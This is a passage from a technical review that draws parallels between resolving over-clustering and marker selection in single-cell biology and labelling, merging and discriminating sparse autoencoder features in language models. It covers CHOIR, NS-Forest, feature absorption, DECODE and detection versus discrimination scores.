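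Sant and colleagues checked for under-clustering using 48,879 real cells pooled from 190 cancer cell lines. Cells from different lines should never share a cluster. Of the six methods tested, only CHOIR separated all 190 lines.

CHOIR also divided some of the cell lines further. It numbers its clusters from largest to smallest, and Sant and colleagues discuss cluster 346, so there must have been at least 346 clusters for the 190 lines. They examined two of the divided lines, a melanoma line and a breast cancer line. In both, one cluster contained proliferating cells and the other contained non-proliferating cells. Larger, independent datasets from the same lines showed the same distinction, so those divisions were real. The other extra clusters may also be real, but two examples are too few to show that they are.

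The most useful test for work on features relied on evidence that the clustering had not used. Sant and colleagues took a dataset of 159,827 human blood cells with measurements of both RNA and 228 surface proteins. They clustered the cells by RNA alone, then looked for protein differences between the 50 closest pairs of clusters. If a pair had none, they counted the split as likely over-clustering. Their method, CHOIR, found 23 clusters at its best setting, and each differed from its neighbours in several proteins. Some competing methods found fewer clusters, and others found more but had at least one pair with no protein differences.

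The proteins weren't used to make the clusters, so double dipping can't explain these differences. The test is less reliable when it finds no difference. A panel of 228 proteins contains much less information than the RNA data, so two clusters that match on every protein could still differ in ways the panel doesn't cover. Sant and colleagues therefore call such cases "likely" over-clustering.

DenAdel and colleagues judged CHOIR less favourably. In mouse limb muscle, where human annotators had identified six cell types, callback found six clusters and CHOIR found 16. Across the 20 tissues, callback agreed best with the annotators in 17 and CHOIR in one. Each group found that its own method did best, but the groups used different standards. DenAdel and colleagues counted a division as wrong if the original annotators had not made it. Sant and colleagues avoided that standard because published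 annotations favour methods similar to the ones the annotators used. Some of the 16 muscle clusters could be real states, like the proliferating cancer cells, or just noise. An annotator has to decide whether a temporary state deserves its own cluster before using any of these tests to judge whether there are too many clusters.

### How sparse autoencoders divide concepts

SAEs also produce more units than a reader might want. The main reason is usually the training penalty on the number or strength of active features, rather than noise.

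Feature splitting spreads one concept over several features. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "mathematics" feature that divides into separate features for algebra, geometry and other branches. These narrower features can be good units, and labels such as "algebra" would distinguish them, but an explainer might label them all "mathematics".

In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires on them instead. For example, a feature that fires on words starting with S might not fire on "short" or "small" because each of those words has its own feature. Jin and colleagues credit the discovery of absorption to Chanin and colleagues (2024), who found it in hundreds of SAEs.

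Absorption happens because it reduces the training penalty. Suppose that the model's activation vector for "short" contains a component of size 3 in the direction for "starts with S", and a component of size 4 in a direction specific to the word. The two directions are at right angles. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each component, the total activation is 3 + 4 = 7. If it has a single "short" feature that points in the combined direction, the activation is only

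$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5.$$

Using the single feature gives the same rebuilt vector with a lower penalty, so training favours it and the "starts with S" feature does not activate. SAEs that limit the number of active features, rather than their total strength, have the same bias because one feature uses less of the limit than two.

Absorption makes labels misleading in a way that is hard to notice. The label "words that start with S" describes the general feature well, and it would score highly on a detection test unless the test texts contained many of the exceptions. An auditor also wouldn't find the problem by looking for features that fire together, because the general and specific features fire on different tokens.

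The training penalty also doesn't prevent arbitrary splits. Suppose that a concept appears on two tokens with strengths 3 and 4. The total activation is 7 whether one feature fires on both tokens or two features fire on one token each. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that distinguishes these cases. For each feature, it squares the activations over a batch of tokens, adds them up and takes the square root. The penalty is then $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ for a single feature and 3 + 4 = 7 for two. It mostly affects features with similar decoder directions, so that unrelated concepts stay in separate features.

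Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. Their penalty reduced both splitting and absorption without making the rebuilt activations less accurate. Another design, the Matryoshka SAE, reduced both further but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty could also suppress distinct features with similar directions. Retraining may give a cleaner dictionary, but it doesn't help someone who has to label an existing one.

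### Continuous variation

Sometimes there is no right number of units. Maturing cells, for example, may pass gradually from one state to another, and a clustering algorithm will divide the gradient into sections. Song and colleagues argue that if biologists accept clusters with no gap between them, they could keep dividing cells indefinitely. Without outside knowledge, they say, nobody can tell whether two such clusters are different types or arbitrary sections of a continuum.

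The tests described above treat gradients differently. ClusterDE compares the real clusters with an artificial division of one continuous population, so it should find few or no markers if the clusters differ only in their position on a gradient. CHOIR compares the real clusters with two random groups. Cells from opposite ends of a gradient are much easier to tell apart than random groups, so CHOIR could keep them separate. A test like ClusterDE is better for an analyst who wants clusters to mean discrete types, while CHOIR is better for one who only needs the clusters to differ.

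Features might divide a continuous quantity in a similar way. For example, a model might keep track of how many characters it has written on the current line, and an SAE could represent this count with ten features, each of which fires over a different part of the line. An explainer might label them all "position in line". The boundaries between them would be somewhat arbitrary, and a larger dictionary might use 20 features instead. But merging them would lose the position, which is the information they carry. It would be better to treat them as a series and put the range in each label, such as "position in line, characters 30 to 45". This is a proposal by analogy with cell gradients, and it would only work if the ranges were narrow and overlapped little.

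### How often splits are arbitrary

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system to help people find features that automated interpretability has handled badly. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 texts that activated it and labels from three explainers.

DECODE divides the work into three stages. In the first, an expert compares pairs of features with similar decoder directions and looks for *incoherent splitting*, where two features divide one concept without a meaningful boundary. The second stage tests whether a feature's labels fit the texts that activate it. In the third, the expert decides whether the explainers missed a pattern in the wording or context for each remaining feature, or whether the feature is noisy, with no coherent pattern to describe.

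No expert could inspect all 16,384 features, so a classifier is trained on the expert's judgements of some features and predicts judgements for the rest. Three experts, working separately, each completed the stages in about two hours.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared by hand | 59 | 79 | 59 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
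| Missed wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

One expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature fired only on "state". Both labels were accurate, and the expert noticed the problem only after reading the two sets of texts side by side. This looks like absorption. It also shows that arbitrary splits and shared labels are separate problems, because counting shared labels would have missed this pair if the labels were worded differently.

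All three experts found incoherent splitting in fewer than 0.4% of the features, which is probably an underestimate. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' results with a reference set of 233 features that one author had labelled more slowly, after consulting a language model's judgements. In their sessions, the experts had identified only 23% to 44% of the features that this author put under incoherent splitting. Experts using DECODE also don't compare features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity below 0.40, so they would miss arbitrary splits between those.

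Even if the true number were ten times the highest count, incoherent splitting would affect less than 4% of the features. McCann found shared labels on 82% of the features in a different and much narrower set. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and larger dictionaries may split concepts more often than this one. But the figures suggest that most features with the same label need better labels rather than merging.

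Between 43% and 46% of the features in the catalogue were judged noisy, although most of those judgements came from the classifier, which was much less reliable than the experts' own inspection. If two features have the same label and it describes neither accurately, an auditor can't tell from the match whether they are alike. The auditor should therefore check that the labels are accurate before deciding whether to merge the features.

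### A merge test for two features

DECODE relies on people reading texts, and its experts looked only at what activates each feature. A test like CHOIR's could add statistical evidence. None of the work discussed here has applied CHOIR to features, so what follows is a proposal.

Training a classifier to distinguish tokens on which only feature A fires from tokens on which only feature B fires would not show whether the two features should be merged. If the classifier is given the features' activations, it will always be right, because the researcher used those activations to sort the tokens. Giving it the model's activations at that layer has the same problem, since the SAE computes both features from them. This is an extreme form of double dipping, which means using the same data to define groups and to test whether they differ.

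The evidence has to come from something that did not define the features, just as the surface proteins did not define the clusters. One candidate is each feature's effect on the model's output. Researchers already use such effects to evaluate whole SAEs. Jin and colleagues, for example, used a benchmark called RAVEL, which changes feature activations to find out whether they control one attribute, such as a city's continent, without affecting others. For a pair of features with the same label, the test could work like this:

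1. Collect several hundred texts in which at least one of the two features fires, leaving out any that the explainer saw.
2. At one token in each text, add a small fixed amount of feature A's direction to the model's activations. Record how the probabilities of the next token change. Then do the same with feature B at the same token.
3. Use half of the texts to train a random forest that predicts from the change in probabilities whether A or B caused it. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
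4. Within each text, swap the names "A" and "B" at random, then train and test the classifier again. Repeat this 99 times.

The researcher has to test both features on the same texts. If they tested A on algebra and B on biology, the classifier could succeed by recognising the subject. The texts should also come from different documents, because passages from one document tend to resemble each other. Balderson and colleagues made a similar adjustment for cells, since treating every cell as an independent observation makes small differences look more significant than they are.

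Suppose that 12 of the 99 shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the real names do. The real names count as one more possible arrangement, so

$$p=\frac{12+1}{99+1}=0.13.$$

The p-value of 0.13 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so CHOIR's rule would be to merge the features. But the result does not prove that they are identical. There may have been too few texts to detect a difference, or the features may differ only in contexts that the researcher didn't sample. They may also differ in how they affect words much later in the text, which a test of the next token would miss. A catalogue should therefore keep both entries and record that the test found no significant difference.

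Two features with slightly different directions will usually have slightly different effects, which a classifier could detect with enough texts, so a significant result may not mean that the features represent separate concepts. To judge whether a difference matters, the researcher could adapt the negative controls from biology by choosing random directions at the same angle from A as B is, then running the same test on each. If B is no easier to distinguish from A than these random directions are, the significant result is weak evidence for two separate concepts.

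Another obstacle is the number of pairs, since the 101 "plural nouns" features form 5,050. If the researcher tested them all and divided the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, each pair would need more than 100,000 shuffles to have any chance of reaching significance. CHOIR avoids most pairwise comparisons by keeping clusters separate without testing them if they share no nearest neighbours. A researcher could similarly test only pairs of features from the same SAE whose decoder directions are close.

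### Three outcomes for a shared label

If two features divide a concept arbitrarily, the catalogue should give them one group label and list the members. The pair that the DECODE expert found could be labelled "words beginning with 'sta'", with a note that one member covers "state" and the other covers the rest. The members should keep their own entries because they are still separate directions in the network, and someone who wants to suppress the concept has to suppress all of them. Separate entries also make the grouping easier to undo if a later test shows that it was a mistake.

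If the features are real subtypes, merging them would discard a distinction the network makes. The features for plural nouns in algebra and plural nouns in science are probably an example. They should stay separate, and the annotator has to find what distinguishes them and include it in their labels.

Often the same concept appears at several sites in the network, as with many of the labels that McCann counted. In biology, CHOIR merges two clusters if they come almost entirely from different batches of an experiment, because the batch depends only on how the laboratory processed the cells. Features from different layers should stay separate even if their labels match perfectly, because a feature's layer isn't accidental in this way. The annotator can put the site in the name instead, as in "plural nouns, layer 3 attention output". If only one feature at the site has that label, the full name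 identifies it. If several do, the annotator still has to decide whether they are an arbitrary split or real subtypes.

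## Finding the evidence that separates a unit from its closest relatives

If two features with the same label are real subtypes, an annotator has to find out how they differ before writing better labels. Biologists have the same task with closely related cell clusters, such as two kinds of inhibitory neuron. Many genes distinguish both kinds from the rest of the brain, but only a few distinguish one from the other. Whether an analyst finds those few genes depends largely on which cells they compare.

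### Comparing a cluster with all others or with each in turn

The quickest way to find markers for a cluster is to compare it with all other cells together. The alternative is to compare it with each other cluster separately. Suppose that a dataset has ten clusters of equal size and that clusters A and B are siblings. Two invented genes have these average expression levels:

| | Cluster A | Cluster B | Each of the other eight | A minus all others | A minus B |
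|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Gene 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 3 |

Gene 1 looks like a much better marker for A than gene 2 when A is compared with all other cells, because eight of the other nine clusters do not express gene 1 at all. It looks equally good for B, so an analyst who takes the top gene for each cluster will give both siblings the same marker, even though only gene 2 separates them. The problem is worse in a larger atlas, where the sibling makes up a smaller share of "all other cells".

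Lake and colleagues ranked the gene *CNR1* as the best marker for one inhibitory cluster in the human brain, but Boldog and colleagues then found seven distinct inhibitory types that expressed it (Aevermann, Novotny and colleagues, 2018, *Cell type discovery using single-cell transcriptomics*). Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with Azimuth, a popular annotation tool that selects marker genes by testing for differences in expression. In a lung atlas, many of the genes it selected were highly active across several similar cell types.

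The Seurat package can avoid this by comparing clusters in pairs, but the results are harder to use. With 75 clusters there are 2,775 pairs, and each cluster has 74 lists of genes. If the analyst keeps only genes whose expression in a cluster differs from that in every other cluster, there may be none left. A cluster often needs several markers, each of which rules out different relatives.

### How NS-Forest chooses markers

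Aevermann and colleagues developed NS-Forest to find the smallest set of genes that is enough to pick out a cluster. Version 4.0, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, does the following for each cluster:

1. It calculates the median expression of every gene in every cluster, and drops genes whose median is zero everywhere.
2. It gives each remaining gene a *binary expression score*, which is high if the gene is active in the target cluster and nearly silent in the others. By default, it keeps only genes that score at least two standard deviations above the average. In three human organs, 1–7% of genes passed.
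3. It trains a random forest to separate the target cluster from all other cells, and ranks the genes by how much they helped. It then reorders the top genes by their binary expression scores.
4. For each of the best few genes, it finds the expression level that best divides the target cells from the rest.
5. It tries every combination of those genes. A cell has to pass the cut-off for every gene in a combination to count as a match. The combination with the highest *F-beta* score becomes the cluster's marker set.

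The binary expression score compares the target cluster $T$ with each of the other clusters and averages the results. If $m_T$ is the gene's median in the target, $m_i$ is its median in cluster $i$, and there are $n$ clusters in total, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq T}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{m_i}{m_T}\right).$$

For example, a gene might have a median of 4 in the target cluster and medians of 0, 1 and 4 in three other clusters. The three terms are 1, 0.75 and 0, so the score is 1.75 ÷ 3 = 0.58. Because each term has a floor of zero, a cluster with higher expression than the target counts the same as one with equal expression.

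F-beta combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of matching cells that really belong to the cluster, and recall is the share of the cluster's cells that match. The formula is

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. NS-Forest sets $\beta$ to 0.5, which gives precision more weight. A marker set with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 scores 0.82, but one with precision 0.6 and recall 0.9 scores only 0.64. Liu and colleagues prefer precision because single-cell sequencing often misses RNA that is present, so even a good marker will seem to be absent from some of the cluster's cells.

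The binary expression score and F-beta can both be high when a marker does not separate siblings. In a dataset of 75 clusters, a gene that is equally active in the target and one sibling, and silent in the other 73 clusters, has a binary expression score of 73 ÷ 74, or 0.99. F-beta is more sensitive to the sibling, but only if the sibling is large. Suppose the target has 900 cells, its sibling has 100, and a gene is active in every cell of both and in no others. For the target, precision is 0.9 and recall is 1, so F-beta is 0.92. If the smaller sibling is the target instead, F-beta is 0.12.

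Liu and colleagues therefore added a third measure, the *On-Target Fraction*, which is the gene's median in the target divided by the sum of its medians in all clusters. For the gene with medians of 4, 0, 1 and 4, it is 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44. For the gene that two sibling clusters out of 75 share equally, it is 0.5, so the problem is much easier to notice than it is from a score of 0.99.

### Clusters that remained hard to separate

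Liu and colleagues tested version 4.0 on 75 clusters from the middle temporal gyrus, part of the human cortex. It selected 167 markers, about two per cluster, but these included only 147 different genes because some genes marked more than one cluster. Median precision and On-Target Fraction were higher than with the previous version, while median F-beta was slightly lower.

The average binary expression score of the chosen genes rose from 0.936 to 0.971. A gene would still score about 0.97 if two of the 74 other clusters expressed it as strongly as the target and the rest did not express it at all.

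The new version was meant to help with groups of close relatives, and Liu and colleagues examined three of them. They compared the default filter in step 2 with a mild one that let every gene through, as the old version had:

| Group of neurons | Clusters | Change in On-Target Fraction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP inhibitory neurons | 21 | higher | 0.01 |
| PVALB inhibitory neurons | 6 | higher | 0.07 |
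| Layer 4 excitatory neurons | 5 | higher | 0.37 |

Only the improvement for VIP neurons was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clusters in the other two groups, which is plausible. But when they made the filter even stricter, results got worse for the layer 4 neurons, and precision and F-beta fell across the whole dataset. The stricter filter removed genes that both clusters express but at different levels. These genes may be the best evidence available for telling very close relatives apart.

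They also compared five sets of lung markers on 13 cell types that all five covered:

| Marker set | Genes per cell type | Median F-beta |
|---|---|---|
| NS-Forest | 1–4 | 0.80 |
| Human Lung Cell Atlas | 1–5 | 0.65 |
| CellRef | 2–7 | 0.39 |
| ASCT+B | 3–5 | 0.22 |
| Azimuth | 8–10 | 0.18 |

NS-Forest had an advantage because it chose its genes to maximise F-beta in the same atlas that Liu and colleagues used for the comparison. Its higher score also came mainly from recall. A long list probably has low recall because few cells will pass the cut-off for all ten genes. Median precision was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every set, and NS-Forest's was not significantly higher than any other set's. Confusion between relatives would lower precision, so this comparison is weak evidence that NS-Forest separates relatives better.

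The atlas's own markers came second. Its researchers had repeatedly narrowed the data to one branch of the cell type hierarchy and looked for genes unique within it. This is a practical compromise between comparing a cluster with all the others at once and testing every pair of clusters.

### Why a marker works in one context and not another

Narrowing the comparison can turn a poor marker into a good one. Tan and colleagues showed, for example, that *Lhx1* is a good marker for Cajal-Retzius cells within the hippocampus but not across the whole mouse brain. Its activity in those cells is the same in both comparisons, and only the other cells change.

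Tan and colleagues trace some disagreements between marker lists to the methods researchers had in mind when choosing markers. Under a microscope, a marker usually has to distinguish only the cell types in one slice of tissue, but the difference must be large enough to see. Single-cell sequencing has to distinguish cells from a much more varied sample, but it can use differences too subtle to see under a microscope. Markers also vary between species, and different algorithms produce different lists from the same data.

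Some atlases account for context by naming a subtype in two parts. Duong, Diep and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Spatial and Epigenomic Atlas of Human Adult Lung Topography*, ran NS-Forest separately at each level of their hierarchy. They describe alveolar type 2 cells by the gene *ABCA3*, then add *FABP5* and *DBI* for a signalling subtype, or *MKI67*, *TOP2A* and *CIT* for dividing cells. Eight lung clusters express those last three genes, so the genes would be poor markers by themselves. They can pick out dividing type 2 cells only because *ABCA3* has already narrowed the choice to type 2 cells.

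A gene that the target does not express can also separate it from a sibling. Duong and colleagues divide one group of secretory cells by whether they express *SCGB1A1*. The cells just before the terminal bronchioles, the lung's smallest purely conducting airways, express it, and those farther down do not. Aevermann and colleagues likewise defined one type of interneuron by three genes it expresses and two it does not. NS-Forest 4.0 would not choose such a negative marker, because a gene that is silent in the target cannot have a high binary expression score. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation because negative markers are difficult to use in some laboratory experiments. Feature labels don't have to work in those experiments, so an annotator can write "but not in code" whenever it helps.

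### Language models as cell type annotators

Researchers have also named clusters by giving a language model a list of marker genes and asking for the cell type. The GPTCelltype system did this with GPT-4 in 2024, and the review *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling* describes its accuracy as high. A 2025 review, *Advancing automated cell type annotation with large language models*, covers two broader evaluations. One, SOAR, tested eight models on eleven datasets and found that they interpreted the data well without much extra training. The other used the AnnDictionary software on Tabula Sapiens, a human atlas, and found accuracies above 80–90% for most primary cell types.

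Later systems check the model's answer against other information. *CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model with a search of biological databases and was more accurate than existing methods on nine datasets with 303 cell types from 36 tissues. *scHilda* (2026) combines a language model with a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them.

Similar cell clusters are still difficult to label. *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on data that record where in the tissue each gene is active. In most of their errors, the models mistook one cell type for a related one, such as another subtype of the same kidney tubule cell or another immune cell from the same lineage. On a human lymph node, which contains many closely related immune cells, neither model scored above 0.44.

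The ranking of the two models depended on how the researchers made the clusters. GPT-4o outscored Claude on the lymph node by 0.39 to 0.19 with one clustering method, but Claude outscored GPT-4o by 0.44 to 0.36 with another. The models also made a few stranger mistakes, such as when GPT-4o labelled injured kidney cells as hepatocytes, which are liver cells.

A database could catch the liver cells, since they do not belong in a kidney. It would help less with two sibling cell types that have the same markers. *scHilda* gave every method in its main comparison ten marker genes per cluster. If those genes come from a comparison with all other cells, the lists for two siblings may be almost identical. No annotator can tell two clusters apart when both lists contain the same ten genes, even if newer language models have more biological knowledge.

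### Showing the explainer a contrast

Language models that label features usually get even less evidence. A marker list comes from a comparison with other cells, but a standard explainer prompt contains only texts on which the feature fires, so the explainer can't determine which parts of the pattern are unusual.

In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, tested labels on texts that activated each feature's ten nearest neighbours. The judge's accuracy fell from more than 80% to roughly chance. This drop probably overstates the problem, because similar features often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI had not removed texts that activated both a feature and its neighbour.

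One response is to put non-firing texts in the prompt as well. The software's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, describes a contrastive explainer that does this, using an embedding model to find texts that resemble the firing ones in meaning but do not activate the feature. The example settings allow up to 15 firing texts and 5 non-firing texts. This is meant to stop the explainer from mentioning anything the two sets share.

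*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the idea to neurons in image models. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, the method finds a similar image that activates it only weakly. A vision-language model then receives the two sets of images as grids and describes what is present in the first but absent from the second. If the strong images all show dogs on grass and the weak ones show empty lawns, the description should leave out the grass. The paper reports that this produced more specific candidate labels.

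Other methods use contrasts to correct a label after the explainer has written it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for sentences similar to those that activate the feature and uses them to identify labels that are too broad. *automating interpretability with agents* gives a language model tools to search for contrasting texts, change the feature's activation and score its own draft label, so it can revise the label several times.

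He and colleagues instead built the correction into training. For each feature, their explainer proposed several labels, and a second model wrote texts to fit each one. They measured how strongly those texts activated the feature and trained the explainer to prefer labels whose texts activated it more strongly. During training, one feature's label changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to a description of the tags that open and close superscript text. Texts written from the first label never activated the feature, while those written from the last always did.

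This training favours specific labels only indirectly, because the reward does not depend on any other feature. If two features both respond to superscript tags, the same label could receive the maximum reward for each. The reward also depends on the strongest activation among the texts, so a label that covers only part of what a feature does can still score well.

When features share a label, contrasting texts that activate a neighbouring feature are more useful than texts that are merely similar. For the feature for plural nouns in algebra, a search for similar texts that do not activate it might return algebra with singular nouns, such as "the polynomial has a root". These would show the explainer that the feature activates only on plurals, which is already in the label that all 101 features share. Texts that activate a neighbouring feature, such as biology papers about "enzymes", would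 show the explainer that algebra distinguishes this feature.

None of these methods builds its prompt around a particular neighbour. The following procedure, which adapts pairwise marker selection, is therefore a proposal:

1. Among the features with the same label, find the ones that most often fire on the same texts as feature A.
2. For each of these neighbours, collect tokens on which only A fires and tokens on which only the neighbour fires. Leave out tokens that activate both.
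3. Show the explainer both sets, without saying which feature is which, and ask how they differ.
4. Write a label that gives the shared pattern first and the difference second, as Duong and colleagues do with cell subtypes.
5. Check the label on texts that the explainer has not seen.

The last step guards against double dipping, because a language model can nearly always find some difference between two small sets of texts, even if they differ only by chance. Leaving out the shared tokens in step 2 addresses the weakness in EleutherAI's test. If hardly any tokens are left, the two features fire in nearly the same places, and the annotator will have to look for a difference elsewhere.

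### Labels based on a feature's effects

One source of evidence is the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words connected with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. EleutherAI describes another feature that activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could not explain this feature until it was given the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself".

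*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of collecting this evidence. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then shows the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. VocabProj takes less compute but only suggests what the feature does, while TokenChange measures its effect.

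Each label was tested by amplifying its feature while the model wrote some text, then doing the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label. For one group of features from Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time with labels based on the strongest activating texts, 57% with VocabProj labels and 55% with TokenChange labels, compared with 33% for guessing. But labels based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what makes a feature fire. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best overall.

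A label can pass this test without identifying its feature, because the other two features are chosen at random. "Promotes plural verbs" should be easy to match when the alternatives are about cooking and French, but McCann's corpus has 18 features with that label. A harder version would use the feature's siblings as the alternatives.

How often would output evidence help to separate features with the same label? Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both of their tests:

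| Relation between the two labels | Share | Likely use for identification |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Little, since the output repeats what the texts show |
| Each covers a different aspect | 23% | High, since the combination is more specific than either |
| The output label is more general | 23% | Low, and harmful if it replaces the other label |
| No clear relation | 13% | Possible, if both labels are accurate |

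The last column is an inference from their categories, not a measurement. One feature in the second row fires on references to political events and milestones, and promotes words for days, weeks and months. Another of their examples fires mainly on text about business and competition, and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A catalogue may have many features about business and several about war, but probably few that connect the two.

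Output evidence is most useful in later layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) measured how much each feature changes the model's next-token probabilities after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". In two Gemma models, features with strong, predictable effects appeared mainly in later layers, while early layers had more features that were easy to describe by their inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that both their methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may not suit features that are hard to express in words, such as those tracking position in a text.

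A catalogue could have separate fields for what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. Readers could then tell apart two features labelled "plural nouns" if one promotes "are" and the other promotes "were".

### Rewriting "plural nouns"

The annotators' notes in McCann's corpus are detailed enough to start separating some of the 101 features. McCann quotes notes such as "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts", "scientific and coding contexts" and "multiple languages". Other notes record the noun's position in the sentence, or that the feature predicts "are" and "were".

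Take the features with the first two notes and call them A and B. A first rewrite would be:

- **Feature A:** plural nouns in algebra
- **Feature B:** plural nouns in scientific writing

These labels are better than calling both features "plural nouns", but they may not identify the features. If algebra counts as scientific writing, B could fire on "polynomials" too. B's label also partly fits a third feature, C, whose note mentions both science and code. To improve the labels, an annotator would need to know how often each feature fires in each setting.

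Suppose that a language model sorted the texts that activate each feature, with these invented results:

| Kind of text | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Other science | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Code | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | 5% |

We can adapt the binary expression score to this table by using percentages in place of medians. "Algebra" then scores 0.84 as a marker for A, "code" scores 0.94 for C, and "other science" scores only 0.57 for B. B's score is the average of two very different terms, 0.86 for its relative A and 0.29 for its relative C. For labels, the lowest term is more useful than the average, since a reader is most likely to confuse a feature with its closest relative.

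Nothing in the table is common for B and rare for C, so B needs a negative marker:

- **Feature A:** plural nouns, mostly in algebra
- **Feature B:** plural nouns in scientific writing, rarely in code
- **Feature C:** plural nouns in scientific writing and code

A reader could now match each label to the right feature if these three were the only candidates. But B and C might both fire on a biology paper, and the labels wouldn't distinguish them there. The annotator would have to find texts on which only one fires, or compare their effects on the output.

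This use of the binary expression score is also a proposal, and unlike NS-Forest, it requires someone to decide which kinds of text to count. If B and C differ in the position of the noun in the sentence, a table of topics won't show it. The notes are a good source of candidates because an expert has already noticed each one, though not always with confidence. One annotator wrote that a feature fired mainly on objects in prepositional phrases, then added "not sure if spurious".

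A label needs a manageable number of qualifications. A yes-or-no property, such as whether the text is algebra, can at best halve the number of candidates, so separating all 101 features would take at least seven properties. If the catalogue also prints each feature's site, the annotator only has to separate features at the same site. The 101 features occupy 18 sites, so at least one site has six or more features, which would take at least three properties to separate. A label such as "plural nouns in scientific writing, rarely in code; promotes 'are'" contains three and is short enough to read in a list.

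## Testing whether a label picks out its unit

An annotator who has changed a feature's label from "plural nouns" to "plural nouns, mostly in algebra" still has to check that the new label fits that feature better than it fits the other 100. Detection scoring, the usual test, compares a label with one feature at a time, so a good score doesn't show that the label fits that feature best.

### What a detection score leaves out

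McCann proves that if two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test texts, every detection-style score must be the same for both. The score depends only on the label and on which texts the feature fires on.

The premise that two features fire on exactly the same texts is very strong. If it holds, those texts contain no evidence that could separate the features, whatever their labels. But most features that share a label probably don't fire on exactly the same texts, and for these McCann offers only an expectation that their detection scores will be highly correlated.

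A weaker result holds for features that overlap. The judge sees only the label and the text, so it gives the same answers for both features. An answer can be right for one feature and wrong for the other only if just one of them fires on the text. If this happens on 20 of 200 texts, the two accuracies differ by at most 0.10. This limit assumes the researcher tests both features on the same texts. In practice each feature usually has its own test set, so the gap could be larger.

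Two features that hardly overlap can also share a label and both score well. The non-firing texts in a detection test are usually random, and random texts show that a label is too broad only if the pattern it names is common. Most passages contain a plural noun, so if a feature fires only on plurals in algebra, the label "plural nouns" will cause the judge to misclassify many of the random texts and lower the score. But suppose a feature fires only on superscript tags and has the label "HTML tags". If one random text in 100 contains HTML, the judge makes about one mistake on 100 non-firing texts. Every HTML feature in the catalogue could have this label and score close to 1.

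Quite different labels can also get the same detection score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) labelled one feature of the model Pythia 160M five times, each time from a new sample of texts. One label described sections of academic papers, such as abstracts, and another described technical questions on forums. Both had a detection score of 0.60.

### The discrimination score

McCann proposes a further test, the discrimination score, which measures whether a label separates its feature from similar ones. For a feature $f$ it works as follows:

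1. Record which texts in a reference corpus fire each feature.
2. Find the $k$ features most similar to $f$. McCann uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that fire both features divided by the number that fire at least one.
3. For each similar feature $g$, draw $m$ pairs of texts. One text in each pair, $t^+$, fires $f$ but not $g$. The other, $t^-$, fires $g$ but not $f$.
4. Give the judge $f$'s label and each text, and ask for the probability that the feature fires.
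5. Count how often the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability, and average the results over the $k$ features.

In symbols, if $J(t)$ is the judge's probability for text $t$ given $f$'s label, the score is

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big].$$

A label that always separates $f$ from its neighbours scores 1, and one that is equally true of $f$ and its neighbours should score about 0.5. But the formula as written counts a tie as a failure, so "plural nouns" would score 0 if the judge gave every text about plural nouns the same probability. Counting each tie as half a success fixes this.

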